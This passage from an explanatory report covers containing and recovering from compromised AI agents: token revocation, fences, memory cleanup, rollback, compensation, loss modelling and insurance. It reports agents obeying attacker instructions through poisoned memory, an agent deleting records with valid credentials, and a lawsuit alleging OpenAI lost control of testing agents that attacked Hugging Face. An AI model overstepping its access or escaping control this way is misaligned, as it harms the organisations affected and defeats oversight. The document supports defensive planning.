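| Cancel the task | Sub-tasks, messages in transit and actions already prepared |
| End the agent's process | Tokens, scheduled jobs and work on other services |
| Revoke the agent's token | Tokens derived from it, and work that a service has already accepted |

Even after a company cancels a task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end, actions the agent has already started may still go through. In the paper's main example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. After the company takes all three steps, the message is still in the queue, so another program can pick it up and complete the reservation.

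Cancellation is also often only a request. According to Zhan and colleagues, A2A's documentation includes the caveat that "success is not guaranteed", and the widely used connector standard MCP lets the receiving service ignore a cancellation.

Zhu and Wang propose retiring the authority behind the agent's work, so that nobody can issue new tokens under it. Each service then sets up a fence, which checks each action before the service carries it out and rejects any that depends on the old authority. The company also has to account for every message in transit between services. If any service doesn't reply in time, the result counts as "indeterminate", not as a success.

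They tested this in software without any real services. A scheduled action still took effect in both runs where they only cancelled the task, and in the run where they retired the authority without a fence. In the two runs with a fence, the service rejected the action. The test demonstrates the gap but doesn't show how many commercial services could provide a fence. If a service can't, the company has to treat the access as open until the token expires.

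If an agent works for two people and one person's authority is compromised, deleting the agent also stops its legitimate work for the other. Under Zhu and Wang's scheme, the agent can continue if the company explicitly moves it to the second person's authority.

### In what order should a company respond?

OpenAI divides a response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. For a compromised agent in a shared workspace, a practical order would be:

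1. Block the faulty file or message, and pause the agents that have read it.
2. Revoke the compromised agent's tokens and any derived from them. Then try an old token at each service to confirm that it no longer works.
3. Cancel queued messages, scheduled jobs and sub-tasks.
4. Copy the logs, the agents' memory and their start-up files to a place that no agent can read or change.
5. Clear the contaminated memory and replace the start-up files with copies from before the compromise.
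6. Repair the shared files, then restart the agents with new tokens.

If someone has stolen the token, the second step should come first. The fourth step has to come before the fifth, because clearing the memory destroys evidence of what the agent had learned and whom it had told. OpenAI's responders wiped the first message board in July 2026 without realising how much it mattered.

OpenAI recommends that companies automate only clearly limited containment steps that they have approved in advance. Pausing one agent would probably qualify, but a person would need to decide whether to shut down every agent in the company. OpenAI also recommends practising the response before giving agents broad autonomy, with drills that include an attempt to transfer sensitive data.

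#### Clearing an agent's memory

Restarting an agent doesn't remove an instruction from its start-up file, as the *AgentWorm* experiments showed. Deleting one false memory may not be enough either, because the agent may have saved conclusions based on it.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more selective method. Once someone has identified a faulty memory, the method traces everything the agent derived from it. It keeps any conclusion with independent support, removes the rest, and repeats only the steps needed to correct the agent's answer.

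In 150 test cases from shopping, travel and customer support, the selective method corrected the answer 85% of the time and kept every sound memory. The best alternative, which let a language model judge what to repair, corrected it 77% of the time. But the fault came back in 27% of cases with the selective method and 12% with the alternative, which redid more of the work.

Part of the difference may arise because the method requires little support to keep a saved item. It keeps a travel plan that specifies a destination and a budget even if the independent source confirms only the destination. That may be acceptable when the problem is an outdated preference, but after an attack it is safer to wipe everything the agent has saved since the compromise, though this also deletes useful notes.

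### Restoring files and databases

Version history can reverse most unwanted edits, but restoring an earlier version of a whole file erases anything a colleague has added since. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with databases. In one test, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state, so a check against the original would have passed, but it also deleted the new row. A safer procedure changed a value back only if it was still the one the agent had written.

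Suppose the sales agent alters 600 files in 10 minutes and colleagues edit 50 of them before anyone notices. The firm can restore the other 550 automatically. Sorting out the 50 edited files by hand, at five minutes each, would take a little over four hours.

Google Drive and OneDrive can both restore many files at once after a ransomware attack. Google Drive can also pause syncing when it detects an attack on a computer, so that encrypted files don't replace the good copies online. Pausing syncing would not stop the sales agent, because its connector changes the online files directly. Bulk restoration would help, but with the same risk of losing colleagues' later edits.

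Some changes can be undone only if someone prepares beforehand. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work on the same data, each tool saves what it would need to undo an action before taking it. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first copies its structure and contents. CoAgent discards the copy once the agent's session is complete, so a company that discovers the damage the next day needs a separate snapshot. The agent's own token must not be able to delete that snapshot, as it could at PocketOS.

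An event log keeps every change in order instead of only the latest state. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a design in which agents only propose changes. Separate software checks each proposal, adds it to the log and writes the files, and replaying the log rebuilds the project. The larger of two trials involved four agents and 86 logged events. The trials show that the log can reproduce normal work, but neither included an attack, so they don't show that it can remove a compromised agent's changes. Leaving those changes out of the replay could also break later work that depended on them, so the company would still need the provenance graph.

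### Do agents recover well from their own mistakes?

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it got stuck. It restored the agent's workspace files and working context together, and added a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this led to a higher completion rate than continuing, starting again or adding a safety check, with both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version.

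AgentRewind lets the agent decide whether to rewind, which makes sense when the agent has made an ordinary error but not when it is following an attacker's instructions. AgentRewind also can't reverse network requests or calls to outside services.

Outside actions cause a further problem when an agent doesn't know whether they worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which a service carried out a request but the confirmation got lost. An agent that simply tries again may charge a customer twice. Two small Llama models completed 84% of tasks normally, but recovered correctly in only 47% when the fault was added to those same tasks. Simple retrying duplicated an outside action in 53% of trials. Larger commercial models also did worse at recovery than at the original tasks.

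The usual way to prevent duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. When the service supported these keys, agents always recovered without creating duplicates. But only 3 of the 12 test workflows used such a service, so duplicates still occurred in 45% of trials overall. Safe recovery depends on the connected service as well as the agent.

Rollback can cause the same duplication. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a checkpoint may repeat outside actions unless the system has recorded which ones it already sent. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, restoring a LangGraph checkpoint repeated 25 outside actions.

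A perfectly restored checkpoint may also be insecure. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found that rollback can separate a security decision from the facts that justified it. For instance, a restored agent might still have a record of an approval that a manager has since withdrawn. The company should therefore check permissions again before the agent resumes.

The survey *Always-On Agents* found no shared benchmark for comparing recovery methods, and concluded that researchers often claim agents' stored state is recoverable but rarely demonstrate it. For now, a company's best evidence that it can recover is a trial restoration of its own workspace.

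### Compensating for what nobody can undo

When a company can't exactly undo an action, it can sometimes compensate by offsetting the effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies an old database technique called a saga, which divides a long job into steps and pairs each with an operation that offsets it. If an agent orders goods and books a delivery, the saga cancels the delivery and then returns the goods. *Mnemosyne* (2026) records each compensation as a new entry and never deletes the original, which preserves the evidence.

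Compensating for an agent's actions is harder when several agents have built on one another's work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's work may then require coordination with the others. The architecture also requires explicit authorisation for any action that nobody can compensate for, such as sending an email.

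Stopping a message before delivery is the only dependable way to recall it. CoAgent holds external email and payments until the agents with priority have finished, so that the company won't have to reverse them because of a conflict.

A company can't take back a disclosure, but it can make some of the leaked material useless. If the sales agent sends out a file containing a password, the company can change the password, which leaves the old one of little use to a thief. A leaked customer list stays useful, so the company has to check the logs to see which records left the workspace and warn the people they describe.

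## How large a loss should an organisation plan for?

To compare a leaked customer list with 600 altered files, a company has to put a price on each. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a widely used method, estimates the expected annual loss by multiplying the number of harmful events expected in a year (loss frequency) by the cost of each event (loss magnitude).

FAIR also separates a company's own costs, such as redoing lost work, from the costs that follow when outsiders react. Customers may leave, regulators may impose penalties, and people whose data leaked may sue.

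Insurers use the same two quantities, which they call frequency and severity. The table shows US figures for 2025 from Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), and the last column is frequency multiplied by severity.

| Annual revenue of the insured company | Claims per 100 policies | Average cost per claim | Expected cost per policy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 1.39 | $141,931 | About $2,000 |
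| $100 million to $999 million | 5.22 | $758,784 | About $40,000 |
| $1 billion or more | 9.95 | $4,428,494 | About $441,000 |

These averages can change quickly. According to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026), the cost per claim fell from about $215,000 in 2024 for the smallest companies but nearly doubled for the largest. The figures cover every kind of cyber claim and leave out losses that a policy excluded or a company never reported. Nobody has a comparable frequency for incidents involving agents.

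### What do recent incidents cost?

| Study | Average cost | Sample and sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, data breaches | $4.99 million per breach | 602 breached organisations, sponsored by IBM |
| Ponemon Institute, insiders | $742,000 to $842,000 per incident, depending on the type | 354 organisations, sponsored by DTEX |
| Sophos, ransomware | $1.7 million per attack, excluding any ransom | 2,158 victims with 100 to 5,000 employees, sponsored by Sophos |
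| Coalition, ransomware | $269,000 per claim | Coalition's own policyholders |

The studies differ in which losses they count and which organisations they cover. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), for example, includes lost business in its figure. Lost business and detecting and investigating a breach together made up about 63% of the total, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). A firm with 200 staff would do better to start from the insurers' figures for small companies than from IBM's average.

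Breaches that IBM calls "AI-enabled" cost $6 million on average, but that isn't the cost of an authorised agent going wrong, because most were attacks in which criminals used deepfakes or AI-written malware. A separate category, in which attackers compromised an AI system or its data, grew from 13% to 21% of breaches, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). That figure is a share of breaches and doesn't show what they cost.

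Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. But only 40% of organisations used any access controls on their AI models and data, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), so the 92% figure doesn't prove that controls would have prevented the breaches.

#### Does faster containment save money?

The Ponemon Institute reports an average cost of $14.2 million when containment takes less than 30 days and $21.9 million when it takes more than 90. These must be yearly totals for a whole organisation, not costs per incident, because the average organisation had about 25 insider incidents at roughly $770,000 each, which comes to roughly the study's annual average of $19.5 million.

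IBM found a similar pattern for single breaches. Breaches identified and contained within 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and slower ones cost $5.65 million. Complicated incidents probably explain part of both gaps, because they take longer to contain and would have cost more anyway. The studies also measure containment in days, so they can't show what a company saves by stopping an agent in 10 minutes instead of 20.

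#### Theft costs more than encryption

Ransomware claims involving both data theft and encryption cost an average of $302,000, twice as much as claims involving encryption alone, according to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). In one of Chubb's cases, security software largely stopped the encryption, but the attackers took health information and Social Security numbers belonging to more than 4 million people. Chubb paid $4.7 million, including $2.4 million to notify the victims and $1.2 million to monitor their credit.

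That is only about $1.20 per person. IBM's sample covers breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, so its $4.99 million average works out to at least $43 per record. Much of the cost evidently doesn't depend on the number of records, so multiplying a large customer list by a standard cost per record can give a very inaccurate estimate.

### The sales agent's bill

Every input in this example is an assumption. The sales agent goes wrong for 20 minutes and alters 1,200 files. The firm restores 90% of them from old versions, and staff redo the other 120 at $200 each, which costs $24,000. With the cap of 5 edits a minute, the agent alters 100 files, staff redo 10, and the cost is $2,000.

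These totals leave out the cost of interrupted work. If 50 employees can't work for two days while the firm checks which files are safe, at $500 a day each, that adds $50,000. The firm may need the same two days whether the agent altered 100 files or 1,200, because it doesn't yet know how many were altered. In that case the cap lowers the total from $74,000 to $52,000, a saving of 30%, compared with 92% when interruption is left out.

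Interrupted business can cost an organisation far more than repairing its systems. A cyberattack in August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. Chubb reports that the company made a pre-tax loss of £485 million, after a profit of £398 million a year earlier.

Suppose the agent also emails an outsider a file with details of 10,000 people at 1,000 customer companies. A cap on the agent's edits wouldn't prevent this, and restoring a backup wouldn't reverse it.

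| Cost of the disclosure | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and legal advice | $20,000 | $80,000 | $300,000 |
| Notifying 10,000 people, at $1, $5 or $20 each | $10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Losing 2, 20 or 100 customers, at $10,000 profit each | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Penalties and claims by outsiders | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $330,000 | $2,500,000 |

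The central estimate of the incident's total cost, excluding interruption, is $354,000 without the cap and $332,000 with it. The cap reduces the cost of the altered files by 92% but the total by only 6%.

The altered files can cost more than the central estimate for the disclosure. If the firm can restore only half of the 1,200 files and must redo the rest at $1,000 each, the altered files cost the firm $600,000, and the cap would save $550,000. A firm that has never tested its backups can't know whether the disclosure or the altered files would cost it more.

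### Why the average misleads

A single guess for each input hides how uncertain the total is, so FAIR analysts usually give each input a range. They then run a simulation like the one for the permission graph, except that each trial draws a random value from every range. The results show how often the loss exceeds any given amount.

Suppose the firm believes there is a 5% chance that a disclosure would cost less than $50,000 and a 5% chance that it would cost more than $2.5 million. A common choice for costs like these is the lognormal distribution, in which most values are fairly low and a few are very high. A long simulation would then approach these results:

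| Measure | Cost of one disclosure |
|---|---|
| Median | $354,000 |
| Mean | $717,000 |
| Exceeded one time in ten | $1.6 million |
| Exceeded one time in a hundred | $5.6 million |

The mean is twice the median because a few cases are very expensive. The costliest tenth of disclosures would account for about 46% of the total cost.

Real ransomware losses are at least as uneven. The mean recovery cost in Sophos's survey was $1.7 million, but the median was $375,000. The survey also gives the share of victims in each cost bracket. If each victim paid the midpoint of its bracket, the 10% with the highest costs paid about half of the total, and the half with the lowest costs paid about 6%. IBM's average may hide even more of this unevenness, since its sample leaves out breaches of more than 115,380 records.

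If the firm has a 2% chance of a disclosure each year, its expected annual loss from disclosures is about $14,300. But it has no disclosure in 49 years out of 50, and when one does occur, the median loss is about 25 times the expected annual loss, so setting aside $14,300 a year would not prepare the firm for it.

The expected annual loss is more useful for deciding whether a control is worth its price. A control that costs $10,000 a year and halves the chance of a disclosure pays for itself if that chance is above about 2.8% a year. The firm can't tell whether its chance is 0.2% or 20%, so it may not be able to decide this way whether to buy the control. The cost of a single disclosure doesn't depend on that chance, so it is a more reliable basis for deciding how much cash and insurance the firm needs.

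### One connector, many victims

Firms that use the same agent or connector can suffer losses together. In the Salesloft Drift thefts, attackers used tokens stolen from one supplier to access accounts at many of its customers, potentially more than 700.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like this one, each with a 2% chance of a disclosure in a given year. If the disclosures are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 a year and will almost never have more than 40. At the mean cost of $717,000, 20 disclosures cost about $14 million. If every disclosure instead comes from a flaw in one connector that all the firms share, most years have none, but each year has a 2% chance of 1,000 at once, which would cost $717 million. The average annual cost is the same in both cases, as it is with copies of one agent.

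*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) cites an Aon executive who told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. A shared failure is also harder on each victim, because many victims need investigators and lawyers at once and the supplier may not have enough money to compensate everyone.

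### Will insurance pay?

Many cyber insurance policies are written for break-ins, so they may not cover an agent that deletes records with a valid token, as happened at PocketOS. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley reviewing their wording. Most were clarifying existing cover instead of adding exclusions, but some in the industry were discussing exclusions for failures that affect many organisations at once. Some insurers may also treat an agent's costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed.

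By contrast, insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, which covers injury and damage to others. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, introduced an optional exclusion called CG 40 47. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The definition includes any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code, so the exclusion would apply to claims arising from the sales agent.

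This difference between types of policy may explain why some observers think cover is shrinking and others think it is growing. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, argues in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that many companies have lost AI cover without realising it. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM describe four AI losses that would involve different policies: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that their report doesn't specify which policy would pay for each.

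Even a policy that explicitly covers AI may pay much less than its headline limit. Salangsang gives the example of a $5 million policy that limits AI claims to $500,000. Under the assumptions above, about 39% of the firm's disclosures would cost more than $500,000. If a disclosure cost $1.6 million, the firm would have to cover $1.1 million itself, plus any deductible.

The firm can ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a loss caused by the firm's own agent using valid credentials, with no attacker involved. It can also ask whether the answer changes if the same failure affects the supplier's other customers.

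### Claims by outsiders

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

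No court had ruled on these allegations by early December. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The case concerns a developer that was testing models without the usual safeguards, so it is a poor guide to the liability of a firm whose sales agent misdirects an email. But the state wants OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. The amounts would depend on OpenAI's business and behaviour, and might have little to do with how many files its agents copied.

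If courts accept the argument about foreseeability, a company's own records might also become evidence against it, for example if a security review warned about an agent's broad access and the company decided to leave that access unchanged.

Private claims can grow in a similar way. Some companies' terms send each customer's dispute to arbitration, where every claim has a separate filing fee. Chubb warns that with 10,000 claimants, these fees can exceed $10 million before anyone considers the merits. The disclosure in the example involved 10,000 people, so the example's high estimate of $1 million for penalties and claims could be much too low.

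### What can a company call "bounded"?

The firm can state a maximum loss for some actions. If it enforces a cap on single-file edits, the maximum cost of redoing files is the 100 files the agent could alter in 20 minutes multiplied by the highest plausible cost per file. A shared spending budget can also set a maximum for purchases if it reserves enough money for each one.

Where safety depends on how a model or detector behaves, the firm can only estimate the probability of a failure. It might put the chance that the agent discloses customer records this year at 2%, but the true chance could be much higher.

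For some disclosures, the firm can't state a maximum cost. Restricting how many people's records the agent can read limits how many people the firm would have to notify, but the firm can't limit what a competitor does with a price list, how many customers leave or how much a court awards. Insurance pays only up to the policy limit, and the firm owes the rest.

Under these assumptions, the firm could reasonably arrange enough cash and insurance for a $2.5 million disclosure, accepting that one disclosure in twenty would cost more. If it couldn't survive a larger loss, it should keep the customer records out of the agent's reach or remove every way for the agent to send them out.
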